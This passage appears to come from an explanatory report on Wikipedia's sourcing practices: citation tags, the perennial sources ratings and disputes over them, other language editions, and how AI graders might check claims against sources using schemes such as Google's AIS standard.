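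The information page describes the tag as a request to another editor and "never, in itself, an 'improvement'" to an article. Anderka found that editors had removed 70% of the 6.2 million cleanup tags of all kinds used up to January 2012, after an average of 155 days. Of the removed tags, 39% were gone within a week. The average leaves out the 30% of tags still in place, so it understates the typical wait. Anderka also counted any removal as a correction, whether the editor had added a source, deleted the sentence or just taken the tag off. Editors removed tags on particular statements faster than boxes covering a whole article.

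In *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems*, Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues (2025) studied 4,473 quality problems on Wikipedia. They found that problems were fixed faster when more people edited the article, and more slowly when editors cited policies to justify their edits. This doesn't show that citing policy causes delays, because editors may cite it when they already disagree.

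The number of English Wikipedia articles with at least one "citation needed" tag grew from more than 350,000 in February 2019 to more than 550,000 in September 2025. Some of that growth may come from more thorough tagging. Over a longer period, editors reduced the number of articles with no sources at all from 314,663 in December 2010 to about 39,000 in February 2026. The Signpost credits much of this reduction to organized drives in which volunteers work through the list of unsourced articles together.

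A cited source can prove unreliable later, for example when a journal retracts it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that problematic citations to retracted papers stayed in articles for a median of 3.68 years. Editors fixed them sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them, and later when other scholars had cited the retracted paper often. A grader who stores a "supported" label for reuse therefore needs some way to recheck it.

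Readers may also misunderstand the tag. The information page warns that many do not fully understand how the community works, though it gives no figures. Know Your Meme records that people outside Wikipedia have used the phrase to mock advertisements with dubious messages, which suggests they take it to mean "I don't believe this". Users who saw "not yet supported" beside a sentence in an AI answer might read it the same way. A note such as "no source found in three searches" would be harder to mistake for a judgment that the sentence is false.

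## How does Wikipedia rate its sources?

Year after year, Wikipedia's editors disagreed about whether the same outlets were reliable enough to cite. In 2018 they began collecting the results of those arguments in one table, the perennial sources list. Each entry has a rating, a short summary and links to the discussions behind it, so an editor who wants to cite a tabloid can look up what other editors concluded and why.

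### From a complaint to a rating

Anyone who doubts a source can raise it at the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where editors discuss how well a source meets Wikipedia's guideline. For a more formal decision, an editor opens a request for comment. Whoever closes the request summarizes what the community agreed, and that summary normally stands until a newer request for comment overturns it.

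A source generally qualifies for an entry in Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, after two significant discussions or one uninterrupted request for comment. To count as significant, a noticeboard discussion with the source's name in its heading needs only two people commenting on the source's reliability, and any other discussion needs only three. Some ratings may therefore reflect the views of a handful of editors, while more than 200 took part in a 2026 decision about a web archive. The rating alone doesn't show how many editors took part, which is one reason the list's instructions refer readers to the linked discussions.

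Editors also care whether a decision followed procedure. In 2019 they deprecated a group of sources associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, and the news outlet 112 Ukraine was blacklisted with the rest. The next year someone pointed out that nobody had explicitly discussed 112 Ukraine. Editors reversed the blacklisting, discussed the outlet, and gave it the milder rating of "generally unreliable".

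### The five categories and how software enforces them

| Rating | What it means for an editor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Can normally cite the source within its areas of expertise | Associated Press |
| No consensus, or marginally reliable | Has to judge each use separately | National Review |
| Generally unreliable | Should normally avoid the source, and should never use it for information about a living person | AlterNet |
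| Deprecated | Generally may not cite the source for facts, but may cite it for uncontroversial descriptions of itself | The Epoch Times |
| Blacklisted | Cannot save a link to the source unless that link has an exemption | The Points Guy |

Editors still have a lot to judge even when a source has the top rating. A well-established news organization is normally reliable on politics but not on philosophy, and the reliability of its opinion pieces depends on who wrote them. Sponsored articles need particular care because they look like ordinary reporting. Quality can also vary widely within one website. Editors may not use Amazon's customer reviews, but they can rely on Amazon for a book's release date.

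The categories are not quite a scale from best to worst. Blacklisting mainly deals with spam, such as repeatedly adding links to promote a site, and editors can blacklist a source without deprecating it. They have both blacklisted and deprecated some sites, including Breitbart News and Infowars. A grader who converted the ratings into scores from one to five would wrongly treat every blacklisted site as less accurate than every deprecated one.

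Deprecation mostly saves time. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, deprecation formally records that a source already fails the sourcing rules in nearly all circumstances. Many equally poor sources have not been deprecated because nobody has proposed it. For instance, editors would be unlikely to deprecate the satirical newspaper The Onion unless someone seriously argued that it was reliable.

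Software then enforces the decision. A program called XLinkBot typically removes links to a deprecated source if they were added by an unregistered user or an account less than seven days old. More established editors usually see a warning from an edit filter, a program that checks changes as people try to save them. They can save anyway, but the filter tags the edit so that others can find it. If the source is on the blacklist, the edit can't be saved.

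Editors should review each existing citation to a deprecated source rather than remove them all, since the source may be describing its own views or an exception may apply. But they may reasonably suspect that a story is wrong if no source more reliable than a deprecated one reports it. A grader could likewise suspect that an AI answer is wrong if its only support is a deprecated source.

### The Daily Mail

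Editors first deprecated a source, the British tabloid the Daily Mail, on 8 February 2017, a year before the list began. The statement closing the request for comment cited the Mail's "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", and editors proposing to deprecate other sources have usually borrowed that wording since. Editors could no longer normally cite the Mail or its website for facts, or use its coverage to show that a subject deserved an article.

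Some editors objected that the Mail was reliable on certain subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. The closing statement included the point about the past, which leaves room for exceptions for old issues. The Mail strongly contested the decision. In an editorial that month, The Times argued that all newspapers make errors and have a duty to correct them, and suspected that the editors really objected to the Mail's opinions. Jimmy Wales sided with the editors and said the Mail ran "stories that simply aren't true".

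The Times raised a fair question that the decision could not settle. Wikipedia judges a source by its reputation for accuracy, so editors could deprecate the Mail without comparing its error rate with other newspapers'. Examples of fabricated stories are good evidence that a paper has a problem, but they don't show how much worse it is than a competitor that nobody has examined as closely.

Editors upheld the decision in a second request for comment, which Slate dates to 2018 and Wikipedia's deprecated sources page to 2019. They separately deprecated the Daily Mail's sister paper, the Mail on Sunday, in November 2020.

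### Ratings that depend on date, topic and author

In February 2023 editors lowered their rating of CNET, a technology news site, after learning that it had published articles written by AI. They now rate it separately for three periods, and articles from before October 2020 are still considered generally reliable. Editors reached no consensus on articles from the next two years, though they believed that standards had deteriorated after Red Ventures, a marketing company, bought the site. They rate CNET generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began using AI to produce articles that editors found full of errors.

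The split follows the list's general rule that a new rating does not apply to what a source published before it changed. A CNET review from 2015 therefore keeps its earlier rating, despite what the site did in 2022. The episode also made editors suspicious of the owner, Red Ventures. They then questioned its other sites, including Bankrate and ZDNET, and in 2024 someone opened a discussion about all of them.

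Wikipedia's rating of Fox News depends on the topic. In their first major discussion of the network, in 2010, editors decided that it was politically biased but generally reliable. They treat bias and reliability separately because a partisan outlet can still check its facts. In July 2020 they withdrew the "generally reliable" rating for science and politics, citing the network's coverage of COVID-19 and climate change and its reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities.

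After another long debate in 2022, editors rated Fox News marginally reliable on science and politics. They could not use it for exceptional claims and had to decide other uses case by case. By June 2024 the rating had fallen to generally unreliable. These ratings did not cover the local stations that Fox owns or Fox News's reporting on other subjects. Some participants had argued throughout that a steady number of errors and retractions is normal even at a reliable news organization. That argument is hard to answer without comparing error rates, as it was for the Daily Mail.

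Other ratings depend on an article's author or topic. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for people who study the encyclopedia's neutrality, gives the example of Forbes, which editors consider generally reliable only when a staff member, rather than an outside "contributor", wrote the article. Editors consider HuffPost generally reliable except on politics.

A program that looks up only a web domain will therefore misjudge some citations. To apply the ratings properly, a grader needs the publication date of a CNET article and the byline of a Forbes article, and must decide whether a claim cited to Fox News counts as political.

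### Grokipedia and circular sources

Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. Unlike CNET, which had a human-written archive worth keeping, Grokipedia consists largely of text that xAI's Grok model wrote or adapted. By 31 October, Wikipedia's editors had an edit filter to detect links to it, according to The Chenab Times' *Wikipedia Declares ‘Grokipedia’ an Unreliable Source* (2026). The discussion, most of which took place that October and November, ended with editors deprecating Grokipedia.

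Editors regard text from language models as generally unreliable because the models can invent facts and their statements are hard to trace to a source. Editors also worried about copyright, since some Grokipedia entries were nearly identical to Wikipedia's and Wikipedia's license requires reusers to give credit.

Their other main objection was circular sourcing. If Grokipedia copies a sentence from Wikipedia and an editor then cites Grokipedia for that sentence, Wikipedia becomes its own source. This would be a problem even if Grokipedia never made a mistake. The problem wasn't new. The Signpost's *Discussion report* (2022) describes a decision to deprecate the website Royal Central, which lacked editorial oversight and had plagiarized Wikipedia articles.

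An AI grader that finds a claim in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may make the same mistake and count two sources when there is only one. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 frequently cited Grokipedia.

### Archive.today and altered copies

Web pages change and disappear, so editors often add a link to an archived copy. English Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to archive.today, which is unrelated to the Internet Archive. In January 2026, archive.today's operator added a script to the page that tests whether a visitor is human. The script used visitors' computers to flood a small blog with traffic.

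On 7 February, editors opened a request for comment on whether to deprecate archive.today (Mitchsavl, 2026, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*). Some wanted to stop sending readers to a site that ran malicious code. The main argument against deprecation was that many sources survived only on archive.today, so removing the links would make articles harder to verify. The Wikimedia Foundation said it would step in if the volunteers could not agree, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

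On 18 February evidence emerged that the operator had changed some of the archived pages, replacing an alias the operator had used with the name of the blog's owner, whom Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today website* (2026) identifies as Jani Patokallio. The altered pages were copies of another person's blog post, which Patokallio had referred to when writing about the attack. On 20 February the request for comment closed with a consensus to deprecate archive.today, remove the links and eventually blacklist the site.

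One editor complained afterward that a single incident, in unusual circumstances, did not show that the operator tampered with archives in general. No one has shown wider tampering, and most of the copies may well be accurate. But people need an archive most when the original page is gone, and then they have nothing to compare the copy with. An operator who has altered a few pages in a personal feud gives readers good reason to doubt the others.

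Editors had already blacklisted the site in 2013, partly because an unapproved bot was adding links to it, but they reversed that decision in 2016.

The obvious replacement is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, but it is losing access to news. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) cites a Wired report that 23 news organizations were among the sites blocking it. They wanted to keep AI companies from training models on the archived articles. A grader who wants others to be able to recheck a "supported" label should therefore save the relevant passage when making the judgment, because a public archive may not have it later.

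### Most sources have no rating

The list had 356 web domains in September 2021. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a study comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia, put it at 880 in late 2025. Some of the difference may come from how researchers count, because one outlet can have many web addresses. In October 2021, for example, the deprecated sources page listed 20 addresses for Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

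Even the longer list covers a small part of what Wikipedia cites. In the 2025 study, generally reliable sources accounted for 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations, generally unreliable ones for 2.9% and blacklisted ones for 0.04%. Marginal and deprecated sources would add to that total, but most citations probably go to sources nobody has rated.

A source may be missing from Wikipedia's perennial sources list because it is so good that nobody has ever questioned it, because it is so bad that nobody has tried to defend it, or because it covers a subject that few editors work on. By May 2024 the list's introduction included a warning that it is not a comprehensive list of reliable and unreliable sources. A grader should examine an unlisted source, and shouldn't add or deduct points because it is unlisted.

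Ratings also go out of date. The list marks a source as stale if editors have not discussed it on the noticeboard for four calendar years, although the old rating normally stays in force. Editors can reopen a question when they have new evidence or a new argument, but repeatedly restarting a recently settled debate can count as disruption. Anyone who copies the list into a grading program needs to keep the copy up to date. In July 2022, for example, the list rated the Anti-Defamation League generally reliable and had no separate rating for it on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Editors downgraded it on that topic in 2024.

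### Do the ratings change what editors cite?

The most detailed evidence comes from Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*. They followed English Wikipedia from 2010 to 2020, using about 24 million revisions of its 10,000 most viewed articles and another 3 million revisions of 20,000 articles chosen at random. They calculated two scores for each revision. One was an earlier version of reference need, which relied on the 2019 program to decide which sentences needed a citation. The other was reference risk:

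reference risk = sentences that cite a deprecated or blacklisted source ÷ all citations

On average, reference need fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade. By the end, more than 60% of the sentences that the program classified as needing a citation had one.

Reference risk stayed below 1% throughout, but only 54 of the 356 listed domains counted as risky. Citations to "generally unreliable" sources counted as safe, as did citations to sites that editors had never rated. Baigutanova and colleagues therefore call the score a lower bound. They also did not check whether the sources supported the sentences that cited them.

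Subjects often did well on one score and poorly on the other. Biographies had fairly good citation coverage but some of the highest reference risk. Articles on mathematics and physics left more sentences uncited but rarely cited a risky source, perhaps because their editors rely on formulas and equations to support the text. Popular articles did better on both scores, and the researchers found no risky sources in the ten most viewed articles in each subject.

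To see whether a rating made a difference, researchers measured how long citations to risky sources lasted before someone removed them, comparing the year before a source was deprecated or blacklisted with the year after. The median fell from about 146 days to 45. The main result leaves out the Daily Mail and The Sun because editors had argued about their status so many times. Citations to those two newspapers tended to last longer, so the drop describes the less contested cases.

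The timing suggests that ratings lead editors to remove citations sooner, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish this. Editors tend to propose deprecation when they are already frustrated with a source, and they might have started removing citations to it anyway. Reference risk in the most viewed articles also began to fall in 2016, two years before the list existed, though in the random sample it began to fall in 2018.

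Another comparison in the study provides stronger evidence. Before 2018, 0.95% of articles cited at least one of the 54 risky domains, and by March 2022, 0.17% did. Over the same period, the share citing any of 791 sites on Melissa Zimdars's list of false and misleading news sources stayed at 0.65%. If editors had just become stricter about bad websites, citations to Zimdars's sites should have declined too. But the two groups are not closely matched, because Wikipedia's editors chose to rate the sources causing them trouble. The share of articles citing domains on a third list, which has 175, did fall, from under 0.1% to under 0.001%.

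If the ratings did cause the drop, the study can't show which part of the process was responsible. The researchers filtered out edits by bots, so XLinkBot's automatic removals are probably not the explanation. But a deprecated source usually gets a public label, a warning filter and attention from the debate, and any of these could have caused the drop. Crunchbase, a business database, and the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, would make a useful comparison, because editors deprecated both without a warning filter.

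## Are the source ratings fair, and do they hold outside English Wikipedia?

Wikipedia's editors rate sources through discussions that almost anyone can join. Critics, most of them on the American right, argue that the participants lean left and rate outlets accordingly. This criticism grew in 2019, when editors deprecated The Epoch Times, One America News Network, The Daily Caller and The Gateway Pundit, all of which supported Donald Trump.

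### The charge of political bias

In February 2025 the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative American group that monitors the press, reported that Wikipedia had "effectively blacklisted" 100% of right-leaning outlets, while its editors rated 84% of left-leaning ones generally reliable (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). Several newspapers repeated the figures.

The 100% figure uses the word "blacklisted" too loosely. MRC took each outlet's political lean from the media company AllSides, and AllSides' *Wikipedia*, a page on bias claims against the encyclopedia, gives a breakdown. Editors had rated 22 of the 29 right-leaning outlets generally unreliable or worse and had reached no consensus on five. AllSides does not explain the other two. The Washington Examiner, which reported on the count, had a "no consensus" rating, so editors could still cite it after judging the particular use. The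 gap is still large, though. Editors had rated 76% of the right-leaning outlets generally unreliable or worse, compared with at most 16% of the left-leaning outlets.

MRC sampled the outlets on the AllSides chart, which covers online American political news, not a random selection of the press or of the sources Wikipedia cites. AllSides' *Media Bias Chart* (2023) carries a notice that its ratings "do not reflect accuracy or credibility". MRC therefore compared ratings of political lean with ratings of reliability, and had no independent measure of how often any outlet was wrong. Its count shows that editors rate right-leaning outlets lower, but not whether those lower ratings are fair.

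The writer Ashley Rindsberg compared Wikipedia editors' ratings of individual outlets in *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* (2024). Editors rated the right-leaning New York Post generally unreliable and the left-leaning New York Daily News generally reliable. They rated Qatar's state-owned Al Jazeera generally reliable and had no consensus on China's state-owned China Daily and Xinhua. The two New York tabloids make a good comparison because they do similar work, but Rindsberg chose the examples to make a point and did not compare the papers' error rates.

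In *Nine Theses*, his 2025 list of proposed reforms, Sanger wants Wikipedia to "abolish source blacklists". Editors could then cite any outlet where it was relevant, and articles would acknowledge how different groups assess it. Sanger explained how the ratings affect neutrality in an interview with the commentator Tucker Carlson that September. Wikipedia's policy requires articles to represent the significant views published by reliable sources. If Carlson's only defenders write for outlets that editors have ruled out, the article about him will not defend him, and editors will still call it neutral.

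An outlet can get facts wrong and still be the best record of what one side of a dispute believes. This argument does not depend on how many outlets editors had excluded, but Sanger overstated the number. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Melts Down Over Wikipedia 'Blacklist'* quotes him telling Carlson that Breitbart, The Daily Caller, The Epoch Times, Fox News, the New York Post and The Federalist were all "blacklisted". Only Breitbart was. Editors had deprecated The Daily Caller and The Epoch Times and rated The Federalist generally unreliable. They rated Fox News low only on science and politics, and they allowed some use of the Post for entertainment news.

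American officials have taken up the complaint too. In April 2025 Ed Martin, the federal prosecutor for Washington, DC, sent the Wikimedia Foundation a letter accusing it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda, in violation of its duties as a tax-exempt charity. The letter did not identify the actors or give examples, according to a Free Press report quoted by AllSides. Dan Schneider, an MRC vice president, testified about Wikipedia's bias to a House Judiciary subcommittee. Elon Musk objected in January 2025 that Wikipedia accepted "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source, according to CJR's *The Right Takes Aim at Wikipedia* (2025). *The Right-Wing Attack on Wikipedia* (DiResta, 2025) attributes the campaign to Wikipedia's wide use in training AI.

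### What defenders reply

Editors have also given low ratings to left-wing and state-owned outlets. They have deprecated the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News, and the state-owned networks RT, from Russia, and China Global Television Network. They rate Daily Kos, also left-wing, generally unreliable. These ratings show that editors don't penalize only the right, but editors could still be harder on the right, since even with a double standard they could deprecate the worst outlets on the left.

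Another reply is that editors judge accuracy separately from bias. The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025) points to well-rated publications that lean right or serve business readers, including The Wall Street Journal, The Economist, The Telegraph and Reason. It also reviews the discussions behind the low ratings. Breitbart had falsely reported that the economist Paul Krugman had filed for bankruptcy, and had linked the politician Chuck Hagel to a nonexistent group called "Friends of Hamas". Newsmax had settled a lawsuit with the voting-machine company Smartmatic over false claims about the 2020 election. The Wikipedian concedes that the charge of favoring left-leaning sources "isn't entirely baseless", but attributes the gap in ratings to conservative outlets that put commentary ahead of reporting.

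These errors are better evidence about reliability than a count of labels. But a list of an outlet's worst stories has the same weakness as Rindsberg's pairs, because someone chose the examples. The Wikipedian accepts that mainstream outlets also make mistakes, and argues that what matters is whether they check facts and issue corrections. This could be measured by sampling stories from outlets on both sides and counting the errors and corrections, but neither MRC's case nor The Wikipedian's rests on such a sample.

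People may also find it hard to judge a source's accuracy separately from its bias. In *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024), 17 of 20 experts and 17 of 23 ordinary users considered a site's political alignment when they judged its reliability. The ordinary users found alignment especially relevant when they associated a site with the political right. The participants weren't judging sources for Wikipedia, so this is only indirect evidence about its editors.

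Defenders also point out that the discussions are public. Britta Gustafson, replying to Sanger on Techdirt, notes that editors can study each other's contributions to detect biases and conflicts of interest. Sanger objects that readers don't know who the editors are, and found that only 14.5% of the users with the most authority gave a full real name. Editors have a reason to stay anonymous. The Wikipedian describes a plan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to "identify and target" editors it thought were abusing their position. Because of this anonymity, outsiders can check what an editor argued but often can't check whether the editor had a personal stake in the result.

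### Can researchers separate lean from accuracy?

Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza studied the news outlets that English Wikipedia cites and found a moderate liberal lean. They also asked whether editors might be choosing left-leaning outlets because those outlets are more reliable, but the lean seemed to persist after they took reliability into account (Dolan, 2025, *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning*). The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) adds that the lean appeared across topics, even in sports, where conservative-leaning outlets had a larger share of the citations. Their test is better than MRC's because they examined what editors cite and tried to account for reliability.

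The weak point is the measure of accuracy, which came from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates roughly 10,000 outlets. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, object that its ratings are one person's opinions and that studies seldom acknowledge this. They also found that MBFC mixes political lean with accuracy, so failing fact checks made an outlet count as more biased. In an example on MBFC's 2024 methodology page, CNN scored 4 for biased wording, 4 for sourcing and failed fact checks, 9 for choice of stories and 5 for political affiliation. The average was 5.5, which MBFC classed as "moderate left".

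MBFC redesigned its system in 2025. Failed fact checks now make up 40% of the score for factual reporting, sourcing and transparency 25% each, and one-sidedness or omission the last 10%. A researcher who uses this score to control for accuracy is therefore also partly controlling for bias. Yang and Colavizza did their study under the older system, which MBFC explained in much less detail.

The choice of rater can also change the size of a result. AllSides describes an analysis of the sources cited in articles about American politicians. The analysis counted 33,000 left-wing sources using AllSides ratings and 44,000 using MBFC's. It counted fewer than 10,000 right-wing sources with either set of ratings.

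### The Anti-Defamation League decision

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organization that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes data on antisemitic incidents. In April 2024, Wikipedia editors began discussing its reliability on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, antisemitism, and the hate symbols in its online database. About 120 editors took part over two months. Some defended the ADL in every context, while others called it "categorically unreliable".

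In June, Wikipedia editors rated the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including where the conflict overlaps with antisemitism, such as when the ADL labels pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic. They considered it roughly reliable on antisemitism when Israel and Zionism are not involved. They accepted its hate symbol database as evidence that a symbol exists and for simple facts about it, but not for details such as its history. On other subjects, including American hate groups, the ADL remained generally reliable.

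The administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL had acted as a "pro-Israeli advocacy group" and had published misinformation without retracting it. Editors also objected that the ADL had begun classifying pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents and that it used a definition of antisemitism that critics consider too broad.

The ADL condemned the decision as part of a "campaign to delegitimize" the organization, and more than 40 Jewish organizations joined the criticism. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene when the community classifies a source. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, warned that American Jews would have a real problem if journalists began to ignore the ADL's data. Mira Sucharov, a political scientist, saw the decision as a sign that "the Jewish community needs better institutions". In Slate, Stephen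 Harrison pointed out that editors could still cite the ADL on other subjects, although headlines had suggested a complete ban.

Publishing misinformation and leaving it uncorrected is a failure of accuracy. Using a broad definition of antisemitism is different, because two people can agree on everything that happened at a protest and still disagree about whether to call it antisemitic. A grader who knows only that the ADL is "generally unreliable" on the conflict would mark down both kinds of claim. The grader has to read how the AI answer worded the claim, because "the ADL counted this many incidents, including certain protests" may be accurate even where "there were this many antisemitic incidents" is disputed.

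### How rulings on sources changed who edits

*Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) examines what happens to Wikipedia's content when the losers of such arguments leave. Steinsson tracked the introductions of 63 articles from 2001 to June 2020, all on subjects that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He rated the introductions on a five-step scale, from presenting a fringe view without criticism to stating in Wikipedia's own voice that it is wrong. The articles tended to move toward rejecting fringe views, and none moved the other way. For example, the early article on homeopathy set out what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific.

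To explain the change, Steinsson read the archived arguments and sorted editors into two camps. The "pro-fringe" camp wanted to use a wide range of sources and attribute every claim to whoever made it. The "anti-fringe" camp wanted to rely on strong sources and state their findings as fact. In 2005 and 2006, Wikipedia's elected Arbitration Committee ruled on disputes over climate change and pseudoscience, and mainly sanctioned pro-fringe editors. Over the following years, administrators banned some of them and others left or adapted, and each departure made the next argument harder for the pro-fringe editors who remained.

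Source ratings were both a result and a cause of this change. Attempts to ban particular outlets had failed before 2017. Steinsson argues that the vote against the Daily Mail succeeded that year because many of the editors who used to block such proposals had left. Editors deprecated 38 more sources in the next four years. If The New York Times now calls something a conspiracy theory and the New York Post disagrees, an article can state the Times's description as fact. Under the older practice, the article would have attributed each view to the paper that held it.

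One editor with about 65,000 edits, who had sharply cut back on editing, complained that the side with more editors won disputes over contested pages and that policies favored "old media". Another, who had organized a project on conservatism, retired in 2012 and returned only briefly in 2018.

Steinsson considers Wikipedia more reliable as a result, and the homeopathy example supports this. The study is less useful for judging whether editors treat ordinary conservative outlets fairly. It covers only articles on fringe subjects, and its pro-fringe camp includes editors who were more supportive of "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism". A conservative who accepted mainstream science could be grouped with a promoter of homeopathy, so the study can't show which of them the rulings drove away. AllSides cites a finding that conservative editors were six times more likely to face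 sanctions, but this doesn't show whether administrators were punishing opinions or conduct.

The process could also have favored the other side. Steinsson notes that Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules but treated pseudohistory as credible. The group that wins the early disputes can end up deciding what "consensus" means. *Templates and sovereignty*, a study of five language editions, found that a relatively small group of users had created many of the most important rules and presented them as the community's consensus.

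Ratings outside the perennial sources list can rest on even less discussion. Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide, which helps volunteers review new articles, warns that some of its ratings are based on a single discussion and are easier to overturn than those on the perennial sources list. Breitbart, by contrast, has come up at least 16 times on the noticeboard.

### Other language editions

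Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own editors and can rate sources for itself. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, found that only 12 editions had a perennial sources list in May 2023, out of more than 300. Editors were actively maintaining six of the lists. The Persian list had just 14 sources, and the French list did not give explicit ratings. That left four to compare. The English list had 1,156 domains, and 22.9% of English articles cited at least one of them. The other three lists were much shorter:

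| Edition | Articles citing a source on the English list | Articles citing a source on its own list | Domains on its own list | Share of those domains also on the English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 2.4% | 0.8% | 51 | 54.9% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 5.7% | 60 | 15.0% |
| Chinese | 11.5% | 10.0% | 211 | 17.5% |

The Russian list shared only nine domains with the English one. Two editions can list the same domain but rate it differently, so the overlap doesn't measure how much they agree.

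Some sources that English Wikipedia editors reject are common in other language editions. The Russian online newspaper lenta.ru was on the English blacklist, but Russian and Armenian articles cited it often. Chinese articles often cited both huanqiu.com, a tabloid that supports the Chinese Communist Party, and The Epoch Times. Baigutanova and colleagues suggest that such outlets provide information and values specific to a culture or a regime. Editors may also know a local outlet better than outsiders do, or have few independent outlets to choose from, but citation counts alone don't show which of these explanations applies.

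In other cases, local editors may never have judged the source. Sources that English editors had deprecated or blacklisted tended to appear in the same articles in other languages, and translation is one likely reason. Of the Uzbek articles that cited such a source, 73% had begun as translations, as had 58% of the Hebrew ones, but the share was below 5% in large editions such as Russian and German. A claim that appears in English, Uzbek and Hebrew may therefore rest on a single weak source, as with text that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia.

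### Predicting reliability from edits

Most Wikipedia editions have no list of source ratings, so *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) tries to predict a source's rating from how editors treat it. The model uses 52 measurements, such as how long links to a domain stay in articles and who removes them, and does not read any text. Links to reliable sources tended to last longer, and a domain was more likely to be unreliable if the editors removing its links were registered.

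The model's F1 score (1 is perfect) was about 0.80 in English and other large editions, but it fell to 0.65 in medium-sized editions and varied widely in small ones. On climate change, the model beat random guessing in all the large editions but in only 44% of the small ones. When the researchers cut the English data to the size of a smaller edition's, the English model did about as poorly, so a shortage of data probably explains much of the difference.

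D'Ignazi and colleagues used the English list as the answer key for every edition, so a high score in another language means that local editors treat sources much as the English list would suggest. It does not show that the English ratings are correct there, because those editors could share the list's mistakes.

The model wrongly classified ResearchGate, a site where scientists post papers, as reliable. Editors rate it generally unreliable because it does not review what people upload, but they often keep links to it, perhaps because it has free copies of peer-reviewed articles. The rating here applies to the website as a whole, so a grader would still have to assess the individual paper.

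The researchers also tried MBFC's credibility ratings as the answer key. The F1 score fell to 0.61, and MBFC gave a low rating to only 32% of the outlets that the model classified as low in credibility. The two lists shared just 272 sources, and their ratings matched only loosely. Wikipedia's editors rate MBFC as generally unreliable.

Lists can disagree about an outlet even when they agree about its accuracy. Under the Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rules that Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues describe, an outlet with "high" factual reporting gets three points toward its credibility score. It gets three more if MBFC considers it "least biased", but only one more if it is "left" or "right". If neither outlet gets points for traffic or age, the "least biased" one scores six, which is high credibility, while the equally factual partisan one scores four, which is medium. MBFC also deducts up to two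 points if the outlet's home country restricts the press.

Other raters may disagree less with one another. Baigutanova and colleagues cite Hause Lin and colleagues (2022), who found high agreement among several ratings of news sites. Wikipedia's list may be an unusually hard test because it consists of sources that people have argued about.

### Using the list as a lookup table

Suppose a grader deducts points whenever an AI answer cites a low-rated source. If two answers made the same correct claim about American politics, one citing the New York Post and the other the New York Daily News, the first would score lower. Across many answers, the grader would reproduce the gap that MRC counted, whether or not that gap reflects a real difference in accuracy. The grader could avoid some of this by opening the cited article and checking the claim against other evidence.

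A lookup also discards the reason for a rating. D'Ignazi and colleagues merged blacklisted, deprecated and generally unreliable domains into one "unreliable" group. This is reasonable for training a model, but it treats spam, fabricated news and unreviewed uploads alike. In their March 2023 copy of the list, 569 of 1,193 domains were blacklisted and only 184 were generally reliable. The list is therefore much more useful for flagging sources to avoid than for confirming good ones, especially for questions in languages whose outlets English-speaking editors rarely discuss.

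To test whether the ratings are worth using, a developer could have fact-checkers check a random sample of claims from outlets with different ratings and political leanings, without telling them which outlet each claim came from. If low-rated outlets made more errors than high-rated outlets with the same leaning, the ratings would help predict accuracy. If right-leaning outlets were rated lower than left-leaning outlets with the same error rate, the grader would need to correct for that before using the list.

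## How do AI graders check claims against sources?

A source rating describes an outlet, but a grader also has to decide whether a particular page supports a claim. In 2021, when people did most of the grading, researchers at Google and OpenAI published separate schemes for making that decision. Programs now do much of this work, using some parts of the two schemes but not others.

### Attributable to Identified Sources

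Rashkin and colleagues, at Google, called their standard "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. A sentence from an AI system meets it under four conditions:

1. The system supplies the sentence together with P, which is one or more parts of a larger collection, such as two paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. A reader can understand the sentence in its context.
3. A paraphrase that no longer depends on the conversation is a complete statement, which a reader can understand knowing only when someone made it.
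4. A generic hearer would agree, "with a chosen level of confidence", to a sentence that begins "According to P" and continues with the paraphrase.

The date matters for a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". A page that gives his date of death as 29 November 2001 supports the sentence today but did not in 2010. The third condition excludes questions, so the test doesn't apply if a chatbot asks "Have you heard that album?"

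The fourth condition lets whoever runs the test decide how strict to be. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to be strict and not to assume anything beyond the text. Five raters judged each output by answering yes or no to whether it was understandable on its own and, if so, whether the source supported all of it. The majority answer decided each question.

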